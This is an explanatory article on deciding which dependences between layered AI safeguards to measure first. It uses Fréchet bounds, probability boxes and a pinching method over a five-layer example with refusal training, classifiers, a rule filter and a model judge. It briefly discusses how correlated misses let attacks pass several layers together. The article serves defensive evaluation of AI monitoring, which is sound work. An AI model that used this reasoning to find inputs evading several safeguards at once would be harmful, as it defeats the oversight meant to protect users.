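# Which dependencies between AI safeguards to measure first

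## Safeguard layers and the interval of possible system risk

AI developers protect their systems with several safeguards at once. The developer of a chatbot trains the model to refuse harmful requests, then adds one classifier (a model that sorts text into harmful and harmless) to screen what users type and another to screen what the model writes. Some products also use a list of fixed rules or a human reviewer. Engineers call this defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it as a core principle of risk management and describes its growing use. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains that when one safeguard lets something through, another may still catch it.

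The protection that layered safeguards give depends on how often each one fails and on whether they fail on the same inputs. Evaluators usually publish only the individual failure rates. Without knowing how much the failures overlap, they can give only a lower and an upper bound on the risk that all the safeguards fail at once, and these bounds can be far apart. Even a modest system has many overlaps, and each takes work to measure, so it helps to know in advance which measurement would narrow the range most.

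### Layers, misses and joint misses

A safeguard layer is one protection that can stop a harmful request or action. A layer misses when it fails to stop a harmful input, and its miss rate is the probability that it misses an input from a stated set.

A filter's miss rate means little unless the set of inputs is stated, because the rate can vary widely between sets. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested layers that check the actions of AI agents, which are systems that use software tools and so can do things like delete a database. One layer, a filter of 174 text patterns, missed 6.1% of the harmful actions in a collection that its developers had used to patch the rules, and 52.9% in a collection from a domain that the rules did not target.

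What counts as a miss is also partly a choice. One of Yang's judges, a language model that reads each proposed action and gives a verdict, sent 47 of 560 harmful actions to a human for review instead of blocking them. Whether those count as misses depends on whether a human is there to review them.

The joint miss rate of two or more layers is the probability that they all miss the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that the obvious experiment, attacking each defence separately and comparing which harmful behaviours get through, does not measure this rate, because the attacker writes a different prompt for each defence. For every behaviour tested, one prompt could get past a filter that flags improbable text and another could get past a classifier that evaluates meaning, even if no single prompt gets past both.

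Layers in a stack protect against the same harm, so the stack fails only when every layer misses. The usual shortcut for estimating that risk is to multiply the layers' miss rates. In Yang's data, the rule filter missed 13.4% of harmful actions and one judge missed 10.5%, and 0.134 × 0.105 is about 1.4%. This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states outright.

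The rule filter lets through 134 of every 1,000 harmful actions. Multiplying by 0.105 assumes independence, meaning that the judge misses 10.5% of those 134, the same share that it misses of the full 1,000. But the 134 are not a random sample, because they have already passed one check. If whatever got them past the filter, such as unusual wording or a harm that is hard to recognise, also makes them harder for the judge to catch, the judge will miss more than 10.5% of them. It could also miss fewer, if it is good at catching exactly what text patterns cannot. Yang found the product about right for this pair and far too low for pairs of judges.

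The possible error grows with the number of layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. With these same individual failure rates, all ten fail together in one case in ten billion if they fail independently, but in one case in ten if they all fail under the same conditions.

### Chance and ignorance

*Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) describes the distinction risk analysts draw between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation, as in games of dice, which further study may describe better but will not remove. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance, which study can reduce, at least in principle. Uncertainty about the joint miss rate is epistemic, because the rate is one definite number for a given stack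 and population of inputs. Evaluators can reduce that uncertainty by running both layers on the same inputs and counting how often both miss. Whether the next attack will succeed also depends on which inputs turn up, which is a matter of chance.

Ferson and Tucker (2006), in *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers*, handle chance with probability theory and ignorance with interval arithmetic. An analyst who knows only that a risk lies between two values uses both in the calculation, without assuming a distribution between them. The result is a risk interval, which runs from the lowest to the highest system risk compatible with what the analyst knows. It is not a confidence interval, and it does not imply that values in the middle are more likely than those at the ends.

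When a quantity varies by chance and its distribution is also uncertain, analysts use a probability box, or p-box, which is a pair of curves that bound every probability distribution the quantity might have. Ferson and Tucker explain that a p-box bounds a distribution in the way an interval bounds a number. If every miss rate is known exactly and only the overlaps are unknown, plain intervals are enough.

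### The Fréchet bounds

The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 how far the probability of a combined event can range when nothing is known about dependence. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, give the bounds for two events with probabilities a and b as follows:

- Both events happen: from max(0, a + b − 1) to min(a, b).
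- Either event happens, or both do: from max(a, b) to min(1, a + b).

If two events have probabilities a = 0.29 and b = 0.22, the probability that both occur is between 0 and 0.22, and the probability that at least one occurs is between 0.29 and 0.51.

The probability of both events cannot exceed the probability of either one alone, which gives the upper bound min(a, b). The probability of "either" equals a + b minus the probability of "both", because adding a and b counts the overlap twice. No probability exceeds 1 or is negative, so the lower bound on "both" is max(0, a + b − 1). The same identity gives the bounds for "either", which is most likely when "both" is least likely. No tighter bounds are possible without more information, since some pattern of dependence attains each end. For three or more events, the upper bound on "all" is still the smallest probability, and the upper bound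 on "any" is still the sum, up to a maximum of 1.

More overlap between two events therefore makes it more likely that both happen and less likely that at least one does. When safeguards are layered, harm requires every layer to miss, so shared misses raise the risk. When an attacker has two separate ways to cause harm and needs only one to succeed, overlap lowers the risk because the successes more often happen on the same occasions.

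Bounds like these get wide quickly. A single number is more precise only because it rests on an assumption about dependence, though an engineer might reasonably prefer it to a range too wide to settle anything. Ferson and colleagues analyze a pressure tank that might rupture, using a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures of components. Assuming independence throughout gives a risk of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ each time the tank is in use. Assuming nothing about dependence gives a range from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. The first figure is near the bottom of that range, and the true risk could be four times as high. They advise making no assumption about dependence by default and narrowing the interval only with evidence or a good argument. This seems right for AI safeguards too, because an attacker has every reason to look for inputs that beat several layers at once.

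### Four ways to state a dependence

Published results describe the dependence between two layers in several forms, and converting between them requires only the two miss rates. For example, a rule filter might miss 13% of harmful inputs and a model judge 10%.

The most direct form is the joint miss rate. If it is 0.04, then 40 in every 1,000 harmful inputs get past both layers.

Dividing the joint miss rate by one layer's miss rate gives a conditional miss rate, the probability that the other layer misses an input that the first has missed. The judge misses 0.04 / 0.13 = 0.31 of the harmful inputs that get past the filter, against 0.10 of all harmful inputs. The filter misses 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.40 of those that get past the judge, so a conditional miss rate must be reported with the layer it is conditioned on. The conditional miss rate helps in deciding whether to add a layer. Alotaibi and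 Ahmed write the reduction in risk from adding a second layer as the miss rate of the existing layer times one minus the conditional miss rate of the new one. Adding the judge to the filter therefore reduces the risk by 0.13 × 0.69 = 0.09. The reduction would be 0.117 if the layers missed inputs independently, and 0.03 if their misses overlapped as much as possible.

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes/no variables, each equal to 1 when its layer misses and 0 when it does not. The covariance of two such variables is the joint miss rate minus the product p₁p₂, and the variance of each is p(1 − p). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations and rearranging gives

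joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + phi × √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

For the filter and the judge, a joint miss rate of 0.04 corresponds to a correlation (phi) of 0.27. Multiplying their individual miss rates gives the joint rate only when phi is 0. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues, 2022) explains that two probabilities and one correlation completely describe a pair of yes/no events, which is not true of continuous quantities.

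Phi has a couple of traps. It cannot reach 1 when the miss rates differ, because the layer that misses more often must miss some inputs that the other layer stops. Putting the largest possible overlap, p₁, into the formula gives, for p₁ ≤ p₂,

largest phi = √( p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)) ).

The layers' miss rates limit both negative and positive values of phi. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues calculate that events with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 can have a correlation only between −0.327 and 0.763. For miss rates of 0.10 and 0.05 the maximum is 0.69, so a phi of 0.6 between those layers is closer to complete overlap than a phi of 0.7 between layers with equal miss rates. To account for this, Yang reports phi both as a raw value and as a share of its maximum.

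A small phi can also greatly increase the joint miss rate when misses are rare. Two layers that each miss 0.01 of inputs have a joint miss rate of 0.0001 under independence. A phi of 0.1 raises it to about 0.0011, nearly eleven times as much.

Analysts call two layers independent when their joint miss rate equals the product of their individual miss rates. Layers have perfectly positive dependence when their overlap is as large as the miss rates allow, so that the weaker layer misses every input that the stronger one misses. They are mutually exclusive when they never miss the same input, which is possible only if their miss rates add up to 1 or less. For example, layers that miss 0.7 and 0.6 of inputs must both miss at least 0.3 of them. Ferson and colleagues use "opposite" for the smallest possible overlap, whether or not it is zero.

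For the filter and the judge, the forms line up like this:

| Dependence | Joint miss rate | Judge's miss rate, given a filter miss | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 0 | 0 | −0.13 |
| Independent | 0.013 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Some overlap | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Perfectly positive | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

An analyst may also know the direction of a dependence without knowing its size. Ferson and colleagues suggest that, in engineering, a shared manufacture and repair history might justify the claim that components' failures are not negatively related. The joint failure probability then lies between the product of the two individual probabilities and the smaller of them. For the filter and the judge, that range would be 0.013 to 0.10, which excludes the lowest risks but leaves the upper bound unchanged.

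### A five-layer example

In an illustrative system with five safeguard layers, an attacker has two routes to harm. On route A, the attacker asks a model for dangerous instructions, and on route B, they get an agent to carry out a harmful action. A route succeeds only if every layer on it misses the attack.

| Route | Layer | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | R, model refusal | 0.10 |
| A | I, input classifier | 0.08 |
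| A | O, output classifier | 0.05 |
| B | L, rule filter | 0.13 |
| B | J, model judge | 0.10 |

The miss rates are invented round numbers, though those for L and J are close to the pair from Yang's data above. Each input is one attempt by the attacker and covers both routes, so layers on different routes can miss on the same attempt. Harm occurs if either route succeeds.

Suppose first that all five layers are independent. Route A succeeds with probability 0.10 × 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.0004 and route B with probability 0.13 × 0.10 = 0.013. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0004)(1 − 0.013), or about 0.0134, nearly all of which comes from route B.

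Without the independence assumption, the Fréchet bounds for "all" give route A a success probability anywhere from 0 to its smallest miss rate, 0.05, and route B anywhere from 0 to 0.10. By the bounds for "either", the probability that at least one route succeeds is then between 0 and 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. This interval, [0, 0.15], is the baseline before anything is known about dependence. In 10,000 attempts, we would expect about 134 successes if the safeguards were independent, but anywhere from 0 to 1,500 if we knew only the five miss rates.

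The system risk can reach either end of the interval, but it reaches the upper end only if every attempt that O misses also gets past R and I, every attempt that J misses also gets past L, and no attempt succeeds on both route A and route B. If the successes on the two routes overlapped as much as possible instead, and each route's risk stayed at its maximum, the system risk would be 0.10.

Whether the interval's width matters depends on the decision. Ferson and Tucker observe that further study is unnecessary when the whole interval lies below the level of concern. A developer who could tolerate harm on 20% of attempts might therefore need no further study. A developer with a 2% limit who assumed independence would approve the system, even though its risk could be more than seven times that limit.

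Testing two layers on the same inputs would measure one of the missing dependences. Five layers make ten pairs: R–I, R–O and I–O on route A, L–J on route B, and six pairs with one layer from each route. To decide which pair to measure first, the developer can compare them before running any test by pinching, which means hypothetically replacing something uncertain with something more certain and recomputing the result.

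## How a pinching study works

Ferson and Tucker set out the pinching method in 2006 as a way to decide what to study next. Analysts can't measure the value of information before collecting it, so they predict it by pinching each uncertain item in turn and checking how much uncertainty remains in the result. They then rank the items by how much pinching each one reduced that uncertainty.

### The formula

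Ferson and Tucker express the effect of a pinch as a percentage:

reduction = 100 × (1 − unc(R) / unc(T))%

T is the baseline, R is the result with one item pinched, and unc( ) is a measure of uncertainty that the analyst chooses. For a risk interval, the obvious measure is the width. If a pinch narrowed the five-layer example's baseline interval from [0, 0.15] to [0.03, 0.12], the width would fall from 0.15 to 0.09, a reduction of 40%.

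Ferson and Tucker mostly measure the uncertainty in a p-box by the area between its two bounding curves. This extends the idea of width, because when a quantity is known only to lie in an interval, the area of its p-box equals the interval's width. Analysts can also use variance or other measures, which may rank the items differently.

A pinched result always lies inside the baseline, because the baseline already allows for every value the pinched item could take. Pinching one item, or several together, can therefore leave the width or area unchanged but cannot increase it.

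By 2006, analysts who used Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a risk by repeatedly drawing random inputs, had long been replacing one variable with its average to see how much the spread of the results shrank. Ferson and Tucker extended this idea with a way to remove ignorance about a quantity while leaving its chance variation in place, or the reverse. Their journal article *Sensitivity analysis using probability bounding* (2006) also illustrates pinching to precise distributions and to single values.

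Few researchers seem to have taken the method further. *Global sensitivity analysis in the context of imprecise probabilities (p-boxes)* (2017) lists pinching among the available techniques and reports that there are still few publications in the whole area. Ferson and Tucker left it to future research to compare pinching with rival methods and to show that using it is a good idea. When they wrote, the case for pinching rested on its logic and some worked examples rather than on a record of helping researchers choose studies well.

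### Four ways to pinch

Suppose a human reviewer checks the actions that an AI agent proposes. The time per check varies from case to case, and the developer has only rough bounds on how it varies. Ferson and Tucker's four ways of pinching would then work as follows:

- Pinching to a point: every check takes exactly 4 minutes. This removes both the ignorance and the chance variation.
- Pinching to a precise distribution: the time still varies, but the developer knows exactly how often each duration occurs. This removes only the ignorance.
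- Pinching to a zero-variance interval: every check takes the same time, but the developer knows only that it is between 3 and 5 minutes. This removes only the chance variation.
- Pinching to something narrower: the developer's bounds move closer together without meeting.

The first three are extreme cases of the fourth, and they suit different purposes. Pinching to a precise distribution helps in planning research, because research reduces ignorance but cannot stop a quantity from varying. Pinching to a point contradicts the facts if the quantity varies, but it can show an engineer what would be gained by holding it steady.

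The zero-variance interval is less familiar. It applies when an uncertain quantity may turn out to be constant. In Ferson and Tucker's example, a quantity is between 4 and 7, and its average is between 5 and 6. If the quantity is constant, it equals its average, so it must also be between 5 and 6. They add this quantity to a second uncertain one. Pinching the first to the interval from 5 to 6 reduces the area for the sum by 32.3% and lowers the largest possible variance of the sum from 3.42 to 1.2.

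The choice is simpler for safeguard layers because a layer either misses an input or stops it, so its miss rate fully determines its distribution. Learning that rate exactly pinches the layer to a precise distribution, while a pinch to a point would mean that the layer always misses or never does. The five-layer example treats all five miss rates as exact, so only the dependences are left to pinch. Ferson and Tucker class pinching a dependence under the fourth way, because it replaces many possible joint distributions with one.

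### What a dependence is worth

To compare these pinches, Ferson and Tucker add two uncertain numbers, A and B. A has a uniform distribution, so all values between its minimum and maximum are equally likely. Its minimum is somewhere between 4 and 5, and its maximum is somewhere between 5 and 6. B has a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean somewhere between 8 and 9.

If A and B are independent, the area between the bounds on their sum is 2.12. If the analyst knows nothing about how A and B depend on each other, the area is 3.05, or 44% more.

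Ferson and Tucker then take the larger area as the baseline and pinch three items, one at a time. Fixing A as the uniform distribution from 4.5 to 5.5 reduces the area by 32.8%, as does fixing B as the normal distribution with mean 8.5. Assuming A and B are independent, while leaving each as uncertain as before, reduces it by 30.5%. In this example, learning how the two numbers are related reduces the uncertainty about as much as learning the exact distribution of either one.

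The three reductions would be equal if the software were exact. A's highest possible distribution is its lowest one shifted up by 1, and the same is true of B. Under any fixed dependence, shifting both up by 1 shifts their sum up by 2, so the area is 2. Not knowing the dependence adds another 1 for these distributions, for a total of 3. Each of the three pinches removes 1, which is one third of the total.

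The published figures are slightly off because the software approximates smooth curves with steps. Aughenbaugh and Paredis (2007) explain in *Probability Bounds Analysis as a general approach to sensitivity analysis* that the stepped p-box encloses the original one and is a little larger, so a difference of two percentage points between pinches may mean nothing.

### Nominal pinches and pinching ranges

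A nominal pinch fixes an item at one chosen value, such as independence or the middle of an interval. A real study might find a different value, which could reduce the uncertainty by more or by less. Ferson and Tucker therefore repeat each pinch with many other values and report the smallest and largest reductions, which are the ends of the pinching range.

| Pinched item | Dependence in the baseline | Nominal reduction | Pinching range |
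|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of A | Independent | 47.1% | 46.2–50.4% |
| Distribution of B | Independent | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Distribution of A | Unknown | 32.8% | 0–65.6% |
| Distribution of B | Unknown | 32.8% | 32.8% |
| Dependence of A and B | Unknown | 30.5% | 30.4–32.5% |

When the dependence is unknown, the reduction from studying A could be anything from nothing to almost two thirds. The reduction is zero if A is uniform from 4 to 6, the most spread-out distribution it could have. The study would then establish A's exact distribution, but A's values would cover the same range as before. Without information about how those values combine with B's, the bounds on the sum would not change.

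The largest reduction comes if A turns out to be the constant 5. The analyst would then know A's value and would no longer need to know the dependence, because a constant cannot vary with anything.

If the analyst already knows that A and B are independent, the same two findings about A reduce the uncertainty by 46.2% and 50.4%, so studying A is then almost equally valuable whatever the study finds.

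The nominal pinches put A slightly ahead of the dependence, at 32.8% against 30.5%, but the ranges are a better basis for choosing. Studying the dependence would remove about a third of the uncertainty whatever the result, while the amount removed by studying A would depend on what the study found. An analyst who needs some improvement by a fixed date should probably study the dependence. An analyst with good reason to think that A hardly varies might prefer to study A. The range alone isn't enough to decide between them, because it gives no probabilities for the values inside it.

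In other cases, the ranges are enough to rank the inputs. Aughenbaugh and Paredis imagine that pinching one input would remove 30–50% of the uncertainty and pinching another would remove 10–15%. Even the smallest reduction from the first is larger than the largest from the second, so the first is probably the better one to study, though differences in cost could reverse that choice.

### When the range may be incomplete

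Ferson and Tucker warn that they cannot guarantee that the range for the dependence, 30.4–32.5%, is complete. They found it by varying a correlation coefficient from −1 to +1 within a few copulas, which are formulas for combining two distributions into a joint distribution. Two continuous quantities can depend on each other in infinitely many ways, and no simulation can sample them all.

Ferson and Hajagos (2006), in *Varying correlation coefficients can underestimate uncertainty in probabilistic models*, explain that even testing the extreme correlations is not enough, because nonlinear dependences can lead to results outside the range that the analyst finds by varying the correlation. Ferson and colleagues add that a correlation coefficient gives rather little information about how two random variables are related unless the analyst also knows the form of the dependence.

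A pinching range from a simulation is therefore an inner bound, meaning the true range is at least as wide. This doesn't matter for the sum of A and B, because every fixed dependence leaves an exact area of 2, so the true reduction is always one third. The small spread in the published range comes from the stepped curves. In other calculations, the missing part of the range could be large, and the analyst would have no sign of it.

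For two safeguard layers with known miss rates, an analyst can find the complete pinching range by varying only the joint miss rate, from its lowest possible value to its highest. For the rule filter L and the model judge J in the five-layer example, this means recomputing the system risk for joint miss rates from 0 to 0.10.

### The dike

Ferson and Tucker's main case study concerns a dike with a masonry facing that protects it from the waves. They judge its reliability with the formula

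Z = ΔD − H tan(α) / (M √s cos(α)).

The first term is the strength of the facing, which depends on the relative density Δ and thickness D of its blocks. The second is the stress from the sea, which depends on the wave height H, the wave steepness s and the slope α of the facing. If the stress exceeds the strength, Z is negative and the structure fails. The analysts added the factor M because they doubted the formula itself, and they could only place it between 3.0 and 5.2.

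A conventional simulation, which replaces every interval with a uniform distribution and uses best estimates elsewhere, gives a failure probability of 0.0000141, or about one in 71,000. Ferson and Tucker's bounds, which still assume the inputs are independent, run from 0 to 0.044. The upper bound is about one in 23, roughly 3,100 times the conventional figure.

The gap is large enough to suggest that the method might exaggerate, so Ferson and Tucker worked out which inputs produce the upper bound. It occurs when every uncertain value is at the unfavourable end of its stated range, with a steep slope, thin blocks, high waves and so on. The ranges represent what the analysts don't know, so they can't rule that combination out. Ferson and Tucker also ran a two-level simulation that drew the uncertain values at random 10,000 times, and the highest failure probability it produced was 0.008. The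 simulation drew the values independently, so it was very unlikely to put them all at their unfavourable ends at once.

They then pinched each of the six inputs while still assuming independence. The reductions are in the area between the bounds on Z, not in the width of the interval for the failure probability.

| Input | Nominal reduction | Pinching range |
|---|---|---|
| M, doubt about the formula | 53% | 41–60% |
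| H, wave height | 23% | 15–30% |
| D, block thickness | 10% | 9.2–11% |
| α, slope | 6.5% | 3.8–9.1% |
| Δ, block density | 5.5% | 4.7–5.7% |
| s, wave steepness | 3.6% | 2.0–5.2% |

Pinching M gives the largest reduction, H the second largest and D the third, whatever the targets. The smallest reduction from pinching M is 41%, while the largest from pinching H is 30%. The smallest for H, 15%, is above the largest for D, 11%. The smallest for D, 9.2%, is only just above the largest for α, 9.1%, and a gap that small is not reliable in a simulation. The ranges for α, Δ and s overlap, so their order depends on the targets, but this hardly matters for planning, since nobody would study any of the three before M.

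### Why M is worth studying

Ferson and Tucker also calculated how strongly Z responds to a small change in each input. Raising M by one unit raises Z by an average of only 0.07 to 0.30 metres, while the response to wave steepness averages 4.5 to 11.9 metres per unit. Yet pinching M reduces the uncertainty in Z most, and pinching wave steepness reduces it least.

The difference comes from how well the analysts know each input. An input's contribution to the uncertainty is roughly its response multiplied by the width of its possible range. M could be anywhere in a range 2.2 units wide, so it contributes between 0.15 and 0.65 metres. The analysts know the average wave steepness to within 0.002, so it contributes at most about 0.02 metres, even at the strongest response. Block thickness has a response of about 1.6, but the analysts know it to within 4 centimetres, so it contributes less than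 0.07 metres. Doing this for all six inputs, using the middle of each range of responses, reproduces the order in the table.

An item can therefore be well worth studying even if it cannot be used to control the risk. An engineer can strengthen a dike with thicker blocks or a gentler slope, but cannot change M. Learning M would show how strong the dike already is. Likewise, measuring how often L and J miss the same attacks would not change the system's risk, but it could show the developer whether the system needs another layer.

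### Dropping independence

All these figures are based on the assumption that the six inputs are independent. When Ferson and Tucker assume nothing about dependence, the upper bound on the failure probability rises from 0.044 to about 0.24. The lower bound is 0 in both cases. Pinching every dependence to independence at once would therefore narrow the baseline interval of [0, 0.24] by about 82%.

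This is a large share of the uncertainty, but the table of reductions has no row for any of it. Six inputs make 15 pairs, and Ferson and Tucker did not pinch each pair separately, so the dike case cannot show which pairs matter most. A developer who already knows each layer's miss rate would most want the missing rows.

### Pitfalls and replies

Ferson and Tucker mention in a footnote that pinching inputs in Monte Carlo studies has several known pitfalls: the targets are arbitrary, interactions between inputs are hard to handle, and people with an interest in the outcome can game the results. All of these also apply to pinching dependences.

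When the choice of target is arbitrary, it is best to report the whole pinching range. If one item's range lies entirely above another's, the choice of target cannot affect their order. If the ranges overlap, the analyst should leave the order open or decide on other grounds, such as cost. Computing a range takes more computation than a single pinch, and Aughenbaugh and Paredis note that even ordinary pinching takes much more computation than varying each input around a best guess. But the calculation is small for a handful of layers with known miss rates.

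Even a complete range can overstate what a study would achieve if every target in it is a single exact value. Testing two layers on a few hundred inputs would only narrow their joint miss rate to an interval. The analyst can allow for this by pinching in the fourth way, to an interval about as wide as the one the planned test would leave.

Interactions arise because the value of learning one thing can depend on what else the analyst learns. Suppose that A, from the sum above, is uniform from 4 to 6. The exact baseline area is 3. Learning only A's distribution leaves it at 3, learning only the dependence reduces it to 2, and learning both reduces it to 1. Learning A's distribution therefore removes a third of the original uncertainty, but only if the analyst also learns the dependence. A ranking based on single pinches can miss this completely, and its percentages need not add up to 100.

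Ferson and Tucker suggest pinching several inputs at once to study such interactions. The number of combinations grows quickly. The ten pairs in the five-layer example give 45 combinations of two dependences and 120 of three. A computer can handle that many, but readers may struggle with the resulting table. An analyst who can measure only one item at a time can also recompute the baseline after each real measurement and pinch the rest again.

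An analyst can game a pinching study through the choice of target, because several targets may be consistent with the evidence. With the dependence unknown, an analyst who wanted funding to study A could pinch it to the constant 5 and report a reduction of 65.6%. Another who wanted to avoid that study could pinch A to the uniform distribution from 4 to 6 and report no reduction. Both calculations would be correct. A safety team with a limited budget, a supplier of test data and a product manager with a launch date could all have reasons to prefer one target over another.

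Ferson and Tucker name this problem but don't set out a remedy. Reporting the whole range helps here too, because it leaves no single target to choose. If a report needs one headline figure, the analysts can agree on a rule for setting targets before anyone computes a reduction, and apply it to every item. For dependences, the rule might be to pinch each pair to independence. That may well be the wrong value for a given pair, but if the analysts agree on the rule in advance, nobody will have chosen it to favour a particular test.

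Neither precaution protects against mistakes in the baseline. An analyst who gives an item too narrow a range, or assumes that a dependence is already known, makes that item look less worth studying or removes it from the ranking. Aughenbaugh and Paredis stress that the guarantees of probability bounds analysis hold only if the analyst has described the inputs correctly. For safeguards, assuming nothing about an unmeasured dependence by default guards against these mistakes.

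## Fixing one dependence at a time in a fault tree

The rows missing from the dike table are easier to fill in for safeguard layers than for wave heights and block densities, because varying a single number, the rate at which both layers miss together, covers every possible dependence between two layers.

The five-layer example is already a small fault tree. The top event is harm, which the developer wants to avoid, and the basic events at the bottom are the misses of the five layers. Gates connect the basic events to the top event. An AND gate fails only if all its inputs fail, and an OR gate fails if any input does. R, I and O feed one AND gate, L and J feed another, and an OR gate joins the two routes.

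Analysts usually assume that the basic events in a fault tree are independent. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) builds this assumption into its definition of a system's unreliability and calls it standard, on the grounds that the gates capture all the dependencies. The assumption is reasonable when the analyst knows the shared causes well enough to draw them in the tree. For example, a power cut that disables two pumps can be a basic event with its own probability, feeding into both branches. Ferson and colleagues list fire, flooding, vibration and a common manufacturer among such causes, and add that they can often matter more than random hardware failures. For safeguards, a shared cause might be something like unusual wording, which has no obvious probability or clear boundary, so the dependence has to stay in the calculation as an unknown.

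### The procedure

1. List the pairs. A system with n layers has n(n − 1)/2 of them, which makes ten for five layers.
2. Compute the baseline, the lowest and highest system risk compatible with the miss rates and with any dependence that someone has already measured.
3. Pinch one pair to a single joint miss rate, such as the product of the two miss rates, and leave every other dependence unknown.
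4. Recompute the lowest and highest risk, and work out how much narrower the interval has become.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every joint miss rate that the pair could have, from the lower Fréchet bound to the upper one, to find the pinching range.
6. Return the pair to unknown and do the same for the next one. Then rank the pairs by their ranges.

If there is a good argument for narrower limits on a dependence, the analyst should use them in both the baseline and the sweep. Suppose the developer could rule out negative dependence between L and J. Their joint miss rate would then be at least 0.013, and the baseline for the five-layer example would shrink from [0, 0.15] to [0.013, 0.15] before any pinching.

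Step 5 can't be replaced by checking only the two extreme values, because the smallest reduction can occur anywhere in the sweep. The largest reduction always occurs at one end. This is because the highest risk is a concave function of the joint miss rate and the lowest risk is a convex one, so the width between them is smallest at an end.

### Gate by gate, or all at once

The simplest way to compute the bounds is to apply the Fréchet formulas at each gate and pass the resulting interval up the tree. For the five-layer example, this gives the baseline of [0, 0.15]. The analyst pinches L–J by replacing the interval at the AND gate that joins L and J with a single number.

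Ferson and colleagues explain that this always gives bounds that contain the true risk. The bounds are also the tightest possible if each event appears only once in the tree and the gates account for everything known about dependence. When an event appears more than once, the bounds may be wider than necessary.

Suppose the output classifier O guarded both routes, so that harm required either R and O to miss, or L and O to miss. If we work gate by gate, each route has an upper bound of 0.05, and adding these at the OR gate gives 0.10. But harm requires O to miss, which happens on only 0.05 of attempts, so the sum counts O's misses once for each route. Rewriting the condition as "O misses, and so does R or L" removes the repetition and gives the correct upper bound of 0.05. Ferson and colleagues recommend this kind of rearrangement, which can also bring two dependent events together at one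 gate.

Rearranging does not help with a pair like O and J, which are on different routes. The OR gate combines the success of route A with the success of route B, and the dependence between those two events differs from the dependence between O and J. To use a measurement of O–J, the analyst needs to analyze the whole system at once.

Five layers that each either miss or stop an attempt have 2⁵ = 32 possible joint outcomes. The analyst treats the probabilities of these 32 outcomes as unknowns and imposes what is known:

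- No probability is negative, and all 32 add up to 1.
- For each layer, the outcomes in which it misses add up to its miss rate.
- For the pinched pair, the outcomes in which both layers miss add up to the chosen joint miss rate.

Harm occurs in 11 of the 32 outcomes. Four have R, I and O all missing, eight have L and J both missing, and one belongs to both groups. The system risk is the sum of the probabilities of those 11 outcomes. Finding its largest and smallest possible values is a linear programming problem, a standard type of optimisation in which the goal and the constraints are weighted sums.

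Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, describe a program of this kind for fixed individual and pairwise probabilities and trace it to Theodore Hailperin's 1965 work. Song and Der Kiureghian (2003), in *Bounds on System Reliability by Linear Programming*, showed that the approach works for any arrangement of components and gives the narrowest bounds the information allows. The approach can also use partial information, such as knowing only that a miss rate is below 0.10.

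The drawback is that every extra layer doubles the number of unknowns, so ten layers need 1,024 and twenty need about a million. *Bounds on Reliability of Larger Systems by Linear Programming* (Byun and Song, 2020) reformulates the problem to save memory, but this requires solving many smaller problems in turn. The main limit is then the number of constraints instead of the number of components. Few safeguard stacks are likely to be large enough to need this version.

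The program's results are easy to check by hand for a tree as small as the five-layer example. To confirm an upper bound, the analyst needs to show that the risk cannot exceed it and find an arrangement of misses in which the risk equals it.

### Results for the ten pairs

The procedure gives these reductions in the width of the baseline interval, [0, 0.15]:

| Pair | Possible joint miss rates | Reduction at independence | Pinching range |
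|---|---|---|---|
| L–J | 0–0.10 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| I–O | 0–0.05 | 30.7% | 0–33.3% |
| R–O | 0–0.05 | 30.0% | 0–33.3% |
| R–I | 0–0.08 | 28.0% | 0–33.3% |
| O–J | 0–0.05 | 3.3% | 0–33.3% |
| I–J | 0–0.08 | 0% | 0–33.3% |
| R–J | 0–0.10 | 0% | 0–33.3% |
| O–L | 0–0.05 | 0% | 0–13.3% |
| I–L | 0–0.08 | 0% | 0–13.3% |
| R–L | 0–0.10 | 0% | 0–13.3% |

L–J comes first whatever a test finds, because the best possible result for any other pair removes only half as much. The ranges for the other nine pairs all start at zero, so their order depends on what the analyst expects to find.

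### A route with two layers

L and J are the only layers on route B, so their joint miss rate, q, is the probability that the route succeeds. Route A still succeeds with a probability anywhere from 0 to 0.05. The system risk is lowest, at q, when route A never succeeds or succeeds only on attempts where route B does too. It is highest, at q + 0.05, when route A succeeds with probability 0.05 and never on the same attempt as route B. The interval is therefore 0.05 wide for every q, which is 66.7% narrower than before.

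The value of q determines where the interval lies. If L and J are independent, the risk is between 0.013 and 0.063. If L also misses everything J misses, the risk is between 0.10 and 0.15.

Measuring this pair always narrows the interval. A risk of 0.15 is possible only if q is 0.10, and a risk of 0 only if q is 0, so any single finding rules out at least one end of the baseline.

The size of the reduction also depends on the miss rates. If L and J each missed only 0.01 of attempts, the baseline interval would be [0, 0.06], and measuring L–J would narrow it by only 0.01, or 16.7%. In that case, finding I and O to be independent would narrow it by 76.7%. Measuring a two-layer route gives a predictable reduction, but the reduction is large only if the route contributes much of the initial uncertainty.

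### A route with three layers

Suppose a test shows that I and O both miss on a share q of attempts. Route A's risk is then at most q, which it reaches if R misses all of those attempts, and it could still be zero if R stops them all. The system risk is therefore between 0 and q + 0.10, and the width has fallen by 0.05 − q.

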